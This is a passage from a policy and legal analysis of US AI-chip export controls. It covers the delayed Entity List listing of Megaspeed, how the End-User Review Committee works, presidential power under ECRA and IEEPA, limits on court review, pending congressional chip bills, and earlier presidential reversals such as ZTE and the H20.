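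Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 may have made a listing seem less urgent, but a supplier's ban covers only its own sales. Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that Megaspeed kept buying chips afterward, and asked whether the ban had covered subsidiaries such as Speedmatrix. An Entity List entry for each company would have bound every seller of items subject to the EAR.

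Megaspeed denies any violation, and no one has publicly charged it with a crime. It says inspections by BIS, the Malaysian authorities and Nvidia found "no evidence" of illicit transfers, according to Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay in blacklisting Nvidia*. Officials who took those inspections seriously could reasonably have voted against listing the company. But that would be a reason to hold the vote, whatever the result, and it doesn't explain months without a decision.

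### Why a majority may not have been enough

One of the four agencies Bessent named, the US Trade Representative, has no seat on the End-User Review Committee. If the Treasury took part, the other three (State, Defense and the Treasury) had three of the five votes, enough to list Megaspeed even if Commerce and Energy objected. If it didn't, State and Defense had two of the four votes and needed Energy's as well. The published procedures don't specify who decides when the Treasury's participation is "appropriate". Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican who led the push for the listing, also named State, Treasury and Defense as supporters but not Energy, according to Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026).

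Three votes would have mattered only if the committee held a vote. The Treasury's memo may have been a recommendation and not a formal proposal, in which case the committee had nothing to vote on. Or a member may have made a formal proposal that the chair, a Commerce official, did not circulate. The procedures give the chair no deadline for circulating a proposal, and the 30 days begin only when it goes out. An agency can appeal the outcome of a vote, but not the failure to hold one.

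BIS could also have held back a listing that the committee had approved. A final decision counts as clearance by every member to publish the new entry, so a department that lost the vote can't demand another round of review. But the procedures set no deadline for BIS to publish it.

The time limits make it unlikely that the delay came from an ordinary dispute on the merits. Suppose the chair had circulated a proposal on May 31, 2026, the committee had taken all 30 days, and Commerce had lost the vote and appealed at every level:

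30 + 5 + 11 + 5 + 11 + 5 = 67 days

The matter would have reached the President by August 6, more than three months before the listing. A longer delay suggests that the committee did not vote when the Treasury wanted it to, BIS did not publish the result, or the President received the matter but did not decide it. Bessent's remark about the pen suggests that Commerce was responsible, but he is one party to the dispute, and the reports of his interview don't mention a vote.

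His claim about what the President wanted also has a weakness. Bessent said Trump had "made it very clear" that China should get no Nvidia chips above the A100, but the administration had allowed sales of the much faster H200 to China that January. Commerce officials could have concluded from that decision that the President did not want a confrontation over chips.

Other reports support Bessent. The blogger sayssimongreg, in *The Chip Is Out of the Bag*, retells an Axios story that in early November Trump authorized, for the third time that year, a crackdown on companies diverting Nvidia chips. Lutnick was reportedly the only one in the group to oppose it, objecting that new restrictions would start a trade war with China. He reportedly said after the meeting that he would "develop some options and come back". Commerce denies that a related confrontation between Bessent and Lutnick took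 place.

If the Axios account is accurate, Lutnick had lost the argument but could still delay the outcome by taking charge of the next draft. Promising options is an effective way to do this, because other departments can't object to the options until they see them. Whatever the President's legal power to order Commerce to act, in practice he or his staff would have had to notice the delay and press Commerce again.

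Some critics suspect a financial motive. Townhall's *Howard Lutnick Agrees to Testify on NVIDIA After Senate Republicans Threaten to* (2026) reports that Lutnick's sons run Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial firm with ties to Nvidia and to Bitdeer, a Singaporean company that builds AI data centers. The article offers no evidence that these ties affected the listing. Trump said that Lutnick may have delayed to avoid worsening relations with China, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*.

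### The pause in Entity List additions

Megaspeed was one of many companies that BIS did not list. The committee's previous additions date from October 9, 2025, a gap of 410 days. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reports that the last gap of a full year was in 2008. "That was just a complete stop," a former Commerce employee told CBS, adding that BIS officers had found suspicious activity at places in Southeast Asia where Nvidia chips had been delivered, and that their superiors took no action.

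In June 2026 Reuters reported that the government was holding off on listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged, including DeepSeek and the Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). The delay probably matters more for CXMT than for DeepSeek. DeepSeek already needs a license for advanced AI chips because its headquarters are in China, so a listing would mainly extend the requirement to weaker chips and ordinary US technology. CXMT runs factories, and a listing could restrict tools and spare parts that the existing rules on advanced chipmaking don't cover.

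The most likely reason for the pause is the trade truce that Trump and President Xi Jinping of China reached in the fall of 2025, after which BIS also suspended its affiliates rule. In January 2026, Business Standard's *Trump admin pushes out official whose unit banned Chinese vehicles* reported that Commerce had paused actions on both imports from China and exports to China. For example, on January 9 Commerce withdrew a rule on Chinese drones that it had sent to the White House for review months earlier. A rule on heavy trucks was also on hold. These are import restrictions, which a different BIS office writes, so the pause extended well beyond the Entity List.

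Bessent apparently did not object publicly at the time. In January he described relations with China as having reached a "very good equilibrium", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Pushes Out Key Officials Focused on China Tech Threat*. If the White House wanted to protect the truce, Commerce was carrying out the President's policy when it listed nobody, and the agency's own preferences do not explain the entire pause.

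The truce is a less convincing explanation for why BIS did not list companies with no important connection to China. BIS added no one to the Entity List, which is also its usual tool against firms that supply Russia's and Iran's militaries. Avoiding conflict with Beijing would not require BIS to spare a company in Turkey that supplies Russia's military, for example. The complete halt suggests either that Commerce applied the President's policy more broadly than necessary or that the committee had largely stopped working.

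Former officials estimated that BIS lost up to 50 skilled employees over 18 months, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), which cites CBS. Commerce also moved some BIS agents to Lutnick's security detail, usually three or four at a time, out of fewer than 200. The department acknowledged the temporary assignments and cited threats against him. A listing needs a written case for each company, and losing specialists slows the preparation of evidence. But BIS listed Megaspeed and six other firms ten days after Bessent's interview, so it had the staff and evidence for at least those companies.

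By pausing new listings through inaction, a government in trade talks can hold back without publishing a concession and resume later without withdrawing a promise. But Congress and the public can't easily tell who made the decision, because nobody publishes a notice when the committee leaves a company off the Entity List. A company that is listed can read the rule that put it there and petition for removal.

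### Who held the pen for the November rule

On November 15, two days after Bessent's interview, BIS released its rule on renting chips abroad and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Christopher Padilla, an under secretary of commerce in the George W. Bush administration, said it was unprecedented for BIS to distance itself from a rule it had released. According to UA.News, he saw a possible breakdown in coordination among the agencies and thought the public quarrel would send an ambiguous signal to companies, allies and China.

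Padilla's reading is plausible, because BIS gains little from such a sentence if everyone agrees. BIS named the Treasury and the Council, which invited companies that disliked the rule to blame those two bodies.

However, the attribution leaves open how much of the text BIS supplied. On November 12, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported, citing two people familiar with the process, that Commerce was finishing the rule. The rule also has detailed provisions on chip factories and on counting computing power, so the Treasury and the Council are unlikely to have written its 132 pages in a few days without earlier BIS work. They may have taken over a BIS draft, made it stricter and insisted on its release. In that case, BIS's statement would be true of the final text but would understate how much of the rule BIS wrote.

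The Treasury and the Council also could not issue the rule themselves, because it amends BIS's regulations. Under Secretary Kessler issued it in his name. "Holding the pen" therefore covers at least two powers, writing the text and putting it into force. Commerce seems to have lost control of the writing in this case, but it kept the formal power to put the rule into force. It evidently lost control of the timing too, because officials who disown a rule would presumably have preferred to issue it later or not at all.

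Commerce recovered some influence as soon as the rule took effect, because sellers apply to BIS for the licenses the rule requires, and a Commerce official makes the first decision if the reviewing departments disagree. The Treasury, which reportedly wrote the rule, has no vote at any stage, so it depends on other departments to make the licensing as strict as it intended.

The attribution could also matter in court if BIS seeks penalties for rentals that it says its 2023 rule already covered. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie*, courts defer to an agency's interpretation only if, among other conditions, it reflects the agency's authoritative position and its expertise. A company facing a penalty could quote BIS's press release to argue that the interpretation came from the Treasury and the White House. BIS would answer that Kessler adopted the interpretation by issuing the rule. That argument is probably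 sufficient on authority but weaker on expertise.

### Congress, the inspector general and Lutnick

In early December 2026 Lutnick was still Secretary of Commerce and Kessler still ran BIS. Reuters had reported on November 12 that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push Lutnick out, according to The Straits Times. The White House said the same day that Trump had "complete confidence" in Lutnick.

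Congress has mainly sought explanations. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, used a statutory power to demand information about chip controls (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute to Require the Trump Administration to Turn*, 2026). She also pointed out that BIS had listed nobody since October. Lutnick withdrew from a hearing before the same committee on December 1 but agreed to a new date within hours. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, had demanded that Commerce keep all its records on Nvidia and Megaspeed, and he also summoned Kessler. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) confirmed that Lutnick would testify publicly on December 17.

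If senators knew when an agency first formally proposed listing Megaspeed, when the chair circulated the proposal, and when the committee voted, they could tell whether the chair had withheld a proposal or a department had never made one. Commerce's inspector general may also look for these dates. RedState reports that on November 20 the inspector general opened an evaluation of BIS's oversight of advanced chips.

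Ricketts had proposed a more direct remedy, the MEGA Act, which would have imposed a license requirement on Megaspeed immediately and given Commerce 30 days to decide on a listing. BIS listed the company three days after he promoted the bill on social media, so the bill's main purpose is gone. A more useful bill would apply to any company, start the 30-day period when a member agency proposes a listing, and set a deadline for publishing the result. Commerce could still argue against a listing and appeal if it lost, but it would have to do so in front of the other departments.

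BIS has announced no such change to the committee's procedures. When another department proposes a company, the 30 days still begin only after a Commerce official circulates the proposal.

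## Whether the President can direct or override the agencies

If the usual view of presidential power is right, Commerce could hold up the Megaspeed listing only for as long as President Trump let it. He could have ordered Secretary Lutnick to act, dismissed him for refusing, or made the decision himself. The argument for that view runs as follows:

1. The Constitution gives the executive power to the President.
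2. ECRA gives the President the power to control exports, and the Secretary of Commerce exercises it for him.
3. The President can dismiss the Secretary and the other officials concerned at will.
4. When departments disagree about a license, the final appeal is to the President.
5. The President may therefore decide any chip rule, listing or license himself.

Being able to dismiss officials gives the President a great deal of influence over what they sign. Whether a rule would be valid with only his signature is a separate question that depends mainly on ECRA.

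### Control over officials

Article II of the Constitution vests "the executive Power" in a single President. But Article I gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, so in peacetime a President generally needs a statute to stop Nvidia from selling a chip abroad. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The executive power lets a President supervise the people who carry out ECRA, but it doesn't add to what ECRA allows them to do.

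The Supreme Court strengthened the President's supervision of agencies on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had let Congress bar the President from firing Federal Trade Commission members without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. It relied on a 1926 case that gave the President "general administrative control of those executing the laws", as quoted in Congressional Digest's *Opinion of the Court in Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

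The ruling changed little for the Secretary of Commerce or the under secretary who runs BIS, since neither had any protection from dismissal. It could matter more to their staff. Civil servants who review chip licenses have traditionally had legal protection against arbitrary dismissal, which a broad reading of the ruling would weaken. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad".

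*A President Unbound*, a California Law Review essay, quotes the Court's conclusion that "Subordinates who exercise the President's power are subject to removal by him." The Court was deciding who may dismiss officials, and its conclusion leaves open whether the President can make a Secretary's decisions while that Secretary remains in office.

### How ECRA divides the power

Under section 4812 of the U.S. Code, "the President shall control" exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction. Section 4813 assigns the work to the Secretary of Commerce, who acts "on behalf of the President" and must consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The Secretary "shall" keep lists of controlled items and of dangerous foreign persons, require licenses and prohibit unauthorized exports. These duties, listed in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), also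 include telling individual companies that they need a license, which is the basis for is-informed letters.

Other sections also divide the work between the President and the agencies. Under section 4814, the President "shall rely on, including through delegations, as appropriate," the Secretary and the heads of other departments. Under section 4815, the Secretary sets up the licensing procedure, consistent with those delegations. Under section 4817, the President leads the process of identifying emerging technologies, and the Secretary imposes the controls on them.

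Congress named only the President in the section on reviewing how agencies resolve licensing disputes, so in January 2019 President Trump delegated his functions under it to the Secretary of Commerce. According to the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, he required Commerce to coordinate with other departments through the National Security Council's process. The Secretary needs no delegation to keep the control list or require licenses, because Congress assigned him those duties directly. Under the Export Administration Act of 1969, by contrast, Congress had given powers to the President, and in 1977 President Carter delegated most of them to the Secretary by an executive order reprinted in the U.S. Code.

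The President's role in license disputes comes from Executive Order 12981, not from ECRA. In section 4814, Congress only expressed its view that licensing "should be consistent with" the order's procedures. A President can rewrite an executive order, for example to send every application to sell Nvidia chips in China directly to the White House. Until he does, a dispute reaches him only if a department loses at each lower level and its head appeals. If all four departments agree to approve a sale, the procedure does not send it to him.

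### Whether he may decide or only dismiss

Legal scholars have long debated what a President may do when Congress assigns a decision to a department head. Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, defended presidential direction in *Presidential Administration* (2001), published after she worked in the Clinton White House. She proposed that when Congress gives a decision to an executive official, courts should presume that it left the President free to direct that decision. She reasoned that Congress knows such officials serve at the President's pleasure, and that voters can more easily hold a President responsible than a little-known under secretary. Kagan did not think the Constitution required this presumption, so Congress could reject it in a particular statute.

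Peter Strauss disagreed in *Overseer, or "The Decider"?* (2007). He thought a President could consult an official, argue with him and dismiss him, but that the official had to make the decision himself. He pointed to the clause of the Constitution that lets the President demand written opinions from department heads on the duties of "their respective Offices", which would be odd wording if the duties were the President's. Strauss also thought the distinction affects how officials behave. A Secretary who believes the judgment is legally his own has a reason to ask whether the evidence supports a chip rule, while one who believes he must obey only has to find out what the President wants.

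Kevin Stack compared the wording of statutes in *The President's Statutory Powers to Administer the Laws* (2006). Some give a power to an official alone, while others require the official to act with the President's approval or under his direction. If every grant to an official already included presidential control, those words would be unnecessary. Stack concluded that the President may direct an official's decision under a statute only if Congress expressly gave him that power.

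On balance, ECRA's text supports presidential control over lists and licenses, even on Stack's approach. Section 4812 gives the power to the President by name, and the Secretary exercises it "on behalf of the President." Someone who acts on another person's behalf doesn't usually have authority to defy him. One could object that "on behalf of" identifies whose policy the Secretary serves, while "the Secretary … shall" identifies who must act. One could also object that Congress had no reason to tell the President to rely on the departments if he could ignore them. But the statute tells him to rely on them "as appropriate," which lets him judge how much to do so.

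The Secretary has a better case under section 4817, which Lutnick cited in his letter to Anthropic. In that section, Congress gave the President and the Secretary different jobs and made the Secretary responsible for imposing controls. If Trump had ordered the letter and Lutnick had refused to send it, Lutnick could have argued that the decision was legally his. The phrase "on behalf of the President" in section 4813 weakens this argument, because it covers the whole subchapter, including section 4817.

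### A Secretary who refuses to sign

Suppose the President orders a rule that would let Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips in China without a license, and the Secretary of Commerce refuses to sign it because, he says, the sales would strengthen China's military. He cites section 4811, which allows officials to use ECRA's powers "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" that Congress listed, including preserving US military superiority. The President replies that Congress also wanted American companies to stay competitive in global markets, and that the sales would help them do so. Almost any chip rule serves one of these aims and hinders the other to some degree, so the list is unlikely to settle the argument.

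The President could turn to the under secretary who runs BIS, since Jeffrey Kessler issued the November 2026 rule in his own name. But the Secretary, who is the under secretary's superior, could order him not to sign. The under secretary would then have contradictory instructions from two superiors, and an exporter might wonder whether his signature was valid.

Dismissing the Secretary avoids that problem. In 1833 President Andrew Jackson wanted to stop depositing government money in the Bank of the United States, but the law left that decision to the Secretary of the Treasury. When Secretary William Duane refused, Jackson dismissed him and appointed Roger Taney, who gave the order. Jackson got what he wanted without claiming that he could sign for the Secretary, but the Senate censured him and later rejected Taney's nomination as Secretary. A President who dismissed a Secretary over Blackwell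 chips could have an acting Secretary sign the rule within days, but he would still have to defend the dismissal when he asked the Senate to confirm a successor.

The President could also issue the rule himself under section 4812. That would be lawful on Kagan's reading, and probably on Stack's. But Nvidia's lawyers might tell the company to wait, because if Strauss is right, BIS's license requirement would still be in force and a later administration would have five years to seek penalties for the shipments. Nvidia could argue that it had relied on the President. That would be a strong defense, but few companies would want to test it on billions of dollars of chips when a Commerce official's signature would remove the doubt.

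A President who wants to tighten controls can also bypass the Secretary by declaring an emergency and prohibiting the exports under IEEPA. Loosening controls is harder, because an IEEPA order does not by itself cancel a license requirement under ECRA. Before amending the EAR to tighten or loosen controls, the President is required by the U.S. Code to notify two congressional committees and explain the change, but not to get their consent.

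### OFAC and delegated power

The President's authority over OFAC is hardly in question, because IEEPA gives its powers to him rather than to the Treasury. Under the U.S. Code's *Declaration of national emergency by Executive order*, he must first specify the laws under which "he, or other officers will act". A sanctions order then typically authorizes the Secretary of the Treasury to use the President's IEEPA powers, and the Secretary passes the work to OFAC.

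If a Treasury Secretary refused to sanction a company, the President could name it in an executive order. In December 2016, President Obama sanctioned two Russian intelligence agencies, the GRU and the FSB, by amending the 2015 order on cyber activity and listing them in an annex. Most presidents leave the choice of names to OFAC because it has the investigators and can revise the list without another order.

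A President can't delegate more power than IEEPA gives him, even after declaring an emergency. In August 2020 Trump ordered a ban on transactions with TikTok's Chinese owner and told the Commerce Secretary to specify which ones. Commerce tried to stop Americans from downloading the app and US companies from hosting it. Two federal judges blocked the restrictions, largely because Congress had exempted informational materials from IEEPA, such as the videos TikTok's users share.

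The word "property" also limits what OFAC can block. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit held that OFAC could not block certain programs in Tornado Cash, a service that hides the source of cryptocurrency, because they weren't property. The programs ran automatically, and no one could change, own or control them. The ruling would be little help to a Chinese company running a downloaded AI model, because the company controls its copy and the servers that run it.

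### What the tariff ruling changes

On February 20, 2026, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Trump had used it to tax imports from nearly every country. The government argued that the President's power to "regulate" importation covered the tariffs. The Court replied that taxing is a separate power, which Congress grants expressly and with limits when it wants the President to have it. The decision affirmed a lower court ruling against two sets of tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026).

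Ordinary sanctions don't depend on a broad reading of "regulate", because IEEPA also lets the President "block" and "prevent or prohibit" transactions that involve a foreign interest. The Court treated the law's nine verbs as different ways to sanction foreign parties or to control Americans who trade with them. OFAC can therefore still freeze a company's bank account or forbid Americans to rent it servers. The justices ruled only on what IEEPA allows and did not decide whether the threats Trump named were real emergencies.

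The ruling stops a President from using IEEPA to charge for what he could prohibit. For example, he could bar US cloud companies from serving Chinese AI developers, but not impose a 25 percent tax on the service. The Court also noted that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which matters for payments made in return for chip licenses.

Chief Justice Roberts went further in a part of his opinion that only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined. He wrote that a President needs clear authorization from Congress for powers of great economic and political significance, even in emergencies and foreign affairs. With only three votes, that part isn't binding precedent, and Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. But a President who used IEEPA in a way no earlier President had, for example to stop an AI developer from selling a model to Americans,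 could expect at least three skeptical justices.

### Why courts seldom intervene

A company that challenges an agency usually relies on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). It lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or lacks enough evidence, or a rule if the agency wrongly skipped public comment. ECRA exempts BIS from those provisions for nearly everything it does under the statute. The main exception is penalties, which BIS can impose only after offering the accused a hearing.

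Two cases about Chinese companies show the difference. In March 2021 a federal judge suspended the Pentagon's listing of Xiaomi, a phone maker, as a Chinese military company. The Pentagon had relied largely on the company's investments in AI and 5G and on a state award to its founder. The judge found this evidence too weak under the APA, and two months later the Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list.

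Changji Esquel, a textile company that BIS had put on the Entity List over alleged forced labor, couldn't use the APA to challenge its listing, so it argued that BIS had exceeded its authority under ECRA. The provision on listing foreign persons refers to threats such as weapons, terrorism and hostile military programs, and Congress mentioned human rights only in a different paragraph. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing. It held that Esquel was unlikely to show a violation of a clear and mandatory prohibition, partly because ECRA lets the Secretary take other actions necessary to carry out the statute. Under this test, an agency's reading of a statute can survive even if it might lose under ordinary review.

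In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court called such claims "essentially a Hail Mary pass". Judges also tend to accept the executive's predictions about national security, especially when the evidence is classified. Anthropic might still have won a challenge to the June letter, because whether answering a question is an export depends on what a statute means, not on a prediction about danger. But it would have had to show a clear violation, not just that it had the better argument.

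Constitutional claims remain available, including free speech claims that an AI developer might make. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it before President Obama ordered it to sell wind farms near a Navy site. A broker in Kuala Lumpur would struggle to make the same claim because, unlike Ralls, it usually owns no property in the United States. A US chip company would also struggle to show a property right in a license BIS had never granted.

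OFAC's listings are subject to the APA, so a blocked company can make Xiaomi's argument, though judges often defer to OFAC on the facts. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an "agency" under the APA, so a company he names in his own order has fewer grounds to challenge the decision than one chosen by OFAC.

Courts are even less likely to stop a President from loosening controls, because a plaintiff has to show a concrete injury. If BIS licensed a million Blackwell chips for China, Nvidia would have no reason to sue, and a citizen worried about war could not sue over a risk that everyone shares. Members of Congress generally can't sue just because they think an official has ignored a statute. An American cloud company might argue that chips it had ordered went to China instead, but it would have to prove that it would have received them without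 the sale.

### How Congress could bind the President

Congress can set the rule itself, require notice before certain licenses, or restore ordinary court review. Lawmakers have concentrated on the first two.

| Bill | What it would require | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | No sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months | Leaders cleared it for the fiscal 2027 defense bill |
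| MATCH Act | Talks with allies on chipmaking tools, followed by US controls on foreign toolmakers | Leaders cleared it for the fiscal 2027 defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | A way to detect diverted chips | Leaders cleared it for the fiscal 2027 defense bill |
| GAIN AI Act | First refusal for US buyers before sellers export advanced chips to China | Negotiators dropped it from the fiscal 2026 defense bill |
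| SAFE Chips Act | Existing chip restrictions stay for more than two years | Introduced in December 2025, but not among the three bills cleared for the defense bill |

The GAIN AI Act failed despite support in both parties. Senator Jim Banks's proposal would have amended ECRA to make chipmakers certify that US buyers had a right of first refusal, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back On Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025). David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, lobbied against it, and the administration argued that it would burden foreign buyers and push them toward Chinese suppliers. The Senate passed the measure as part of its defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final text that December, as Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025) reports.

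The three bills for 2027 have survived the same stage, when the White House usually presses for final changes. Eastland, citing people familiar with the talks, reports that the bills changed very little. One change softened the MATCH Act by letting foreign toolmakers keep servicing restricted machines in China if they get US permission. Congress had not published the final text by December 4, and both chambers still had to pass it. Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the House's own version of the defense bill had contained no comparable chip provisions.

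Banning Blackwell sales to China for 18 months would take a decision away from the President. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get those chips, so the ban would mostly guard against him changing his mind. It would leave him more discretion over the H200, which his administration has allowed into China case by case.

The AI OVERWATCH Act, as Representative Brian Mast introduced it, used a different mechanism. Commerce would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licenses, and Congress could block a license by enacting a joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026. It is not yet clear whether the defense bill includes this review. ECRA already requires 30 days' notice for some licenses to countries that support terrorism, but it provides no special procedure for blocking them.

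Mast modeled the review on the one for major arms sales, which has a discouraging record. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has not been able to block an executive decision by votes of its own chambers alone. It has to send the President a resolution, which he can veto, and an override takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. In 2019 both chambers voted to stop arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him.

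Congress came close to winning a similar contest over sanctions in January 2019, when a 2017 law gave it 30 days to stop OFAC from delisting Rusal. The House voted 362 to 53 against the delisting. In the Senate, 57 members voted to proceed, three short of the 60 needed. The review still made officials explain the deal before it took effect. Advance notice of chip licenses could be useful in the same way, since nobody now publishes a notice when BIS approves a sale. But a President determined to go ahead would need only 34 senators to sustain his veto.

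### Flexibility or a rule in law

One argument for leaving these decisions to the President is speed. He can respond to a new Chinese chip or a smuggling route within days, while Congress may take years to correct a mistake. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that US companies may have helped China improve its rockets. It did not let the President loosen those rules until January 2013.

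In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who voted for the 1998 law argues that it backfired. Foreign manufacturers began selling satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US restrictions. He warns that new limits on chip exports could likewise lead customers to avoid American suppliers.

The satellite law is a good warning of how long a statute can outlast its usefulness. It is weaker evidence that the Blackwell ban would backfire, because the satellite rules also burdened sales to allies, while this ban applies only to countries of concern. The former congressman also points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. But the growth came while the administration was allowing H200 sales, so restrictions can't be the whole explanation.

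Flexibility also helps a President negotiate, because he can offer China a looser chip rule in return for rare earths only if he can deliver it. Supporters of legislative control object that a control he can trade away may depend more on the state of the talks than on the military risk. A fixed rule would also give companies and allies a better idea of what to expect. Dutch officials would have more reason to restrict ASML's sales if they knew that Washington could not reverse its own policy after a summit.

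As introduced, Mast's bill would let Congress block a license but not grant one, so a President who wanted to keep chips from China would lose nothing. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports that Laura Loomer, a conservative activist, warned that a Democratic House could use the bill to approve chip sales to China, which misdescribes the bill. Sacks raised a more accurate objection when he endorsed a post criticizing the bill for limiting Trump's authority over chip exports.

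Weak court review strengthens the case for a statute, especially one that stops a President from loosening controls. If a President allows a sale that the Congress that passed ECRA would have considered reckless, probably nobody can sue, and a Secretary who objects can be fired the same day. A statutory ban doesn't solve the problem of who can sue, but it gives officials and exporters a clear rule to follow. A chip company that broke it could also face prosecution under a later administration.

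A temporary ban limits the harm if Congress has misjudged the technology. If the 18 months began in late December 2026, the President would regain his discretion over Blackwell chips in about June 2028, seven months before his term ends. By then Nvidia will have been selling Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, for nearly two years.

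## Presidential reversals of export controls since 2018

President Trump has loosened Commerce Department restrictions on sales to China four times since 2018. In three of those cases, his own administration had imposed the restriction weeks or months earlier.

| Case | What Commerce had done | What the President changed | Legal instrument | What the United States got or expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
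| ZTE | Cut the company off from US goods in April 2018 | Told Commerce to get it back into business | A new settlement with BIS | A $1 billion fine, new managers and outside monitors |
| H20 chip | Required a license in April 2025 | Allowed sales that summer | BIS licenses | Rare-earth magnets and 15 percent of revenue |
| Affiliates rule | Extended the Entity List to subsidiaries in September 2025 | Suspended the rule from November 2025 | A BIS rule | A pause in China's rare-earth controls |
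| H200 chip | Reviewed sales under a presumption of denial | Allowed sales to approved customers in December 2025 | A BIS rule and a tariff proclamation | A 25 percent charge |

Commerce officials, not Trump, signed all of the export control documents once the White House had settled the outcome, so no court had to decide whether a President can issue such a document alone.

### ZTE in 2018

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, pleaded guilty in March 2017 to illegally sending US technology to Iran. As part of the settlement, BIS suspended a seven-year ban on supplying the company with anything subject to the EAR. BIS imposed the ban in April 2018 because ZTE had lied about disciplining 35 employees involved and had paid them full bonuses. ZTE depended on American chips and software, and within a month it announced that it had stopped its main operations.

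On May 13, Trump wrote on Twitter that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast" because too many Chinese jobs had been lost, and that Commerce had been instructed to do it. A day later he connected the case to the trade deal he was negotiating with China. Commerce reached a new settlement in June, under which ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and senior managers, and accepted ten years of oversight by compliance monitors chosen by BIS. BIS lifted the ban on July 13.

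The new terms were severe, and BIS could defend them as a better way to change ZTE's behavior than destroying the company. But Trump had justified his decision by citing Chinese jobs and the trade talks, which were unrelated to BIS's reasons for imposing the ban. He also got no trade deal. The United States began imposing tariffs on $34 billion of Chinese imports a week before BIS lifted the ban.

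The Senate passed a defense bill that would have restored the ban, but negotiators replaced that provision with limits on US government purchases from ZTE. The final law also contained ECRA, the main export control statute. Congress passed it weeks after the ZTE reversal but included nothing that expressly stops a President from settling a penalty case for the sake of trade talks.

### The H20 and the 15 percent share

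Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay just below BIS's 2023 thresholds, but in April 2025 the government told the company by is-informed letter that it needed a license to sell the chip in China. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell. In July, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licenses. The license requirement stayed in place, so the government could reverse itself again by refusing the next application.

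Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the sales were part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a negotiating chip. Lutnick and others also defended the sales by arguing that Chinese companies could already get chips as good as the H20 or better, according to Shorouk News' *لجنة في الكونجرس تنتقد السماح ببيع رقائق إنفيديا للصين*, which cites Bloomberg for part of its account. Some officials privately objected to allowing any such exports.

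Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, rejected the technical argument. In a letter described in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, he wrote that the H20 was much better than anything Chinese companies could make at scale, especially in its memory. He also cited reports that Tencent had used H20s to train a large model. He proposed a limit tied to China's own production rather than a new ban, so that US companies could sell chips slightly better than the best ones Chinese factories could make in quantity. This rule would have given the government a test for when to loosen the control, which the trade argument did not.

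In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these chip sales in China as part of a deal to get the licenses, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 percent and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down. In a financial filing that month, Nvidia said officials expected 15 percent or more but had published no regulation requiring it.

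Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which the company denied, and discouraged Chinese firms from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so the 15 percent at stake was about $7.5 million.

### The affiliates rule

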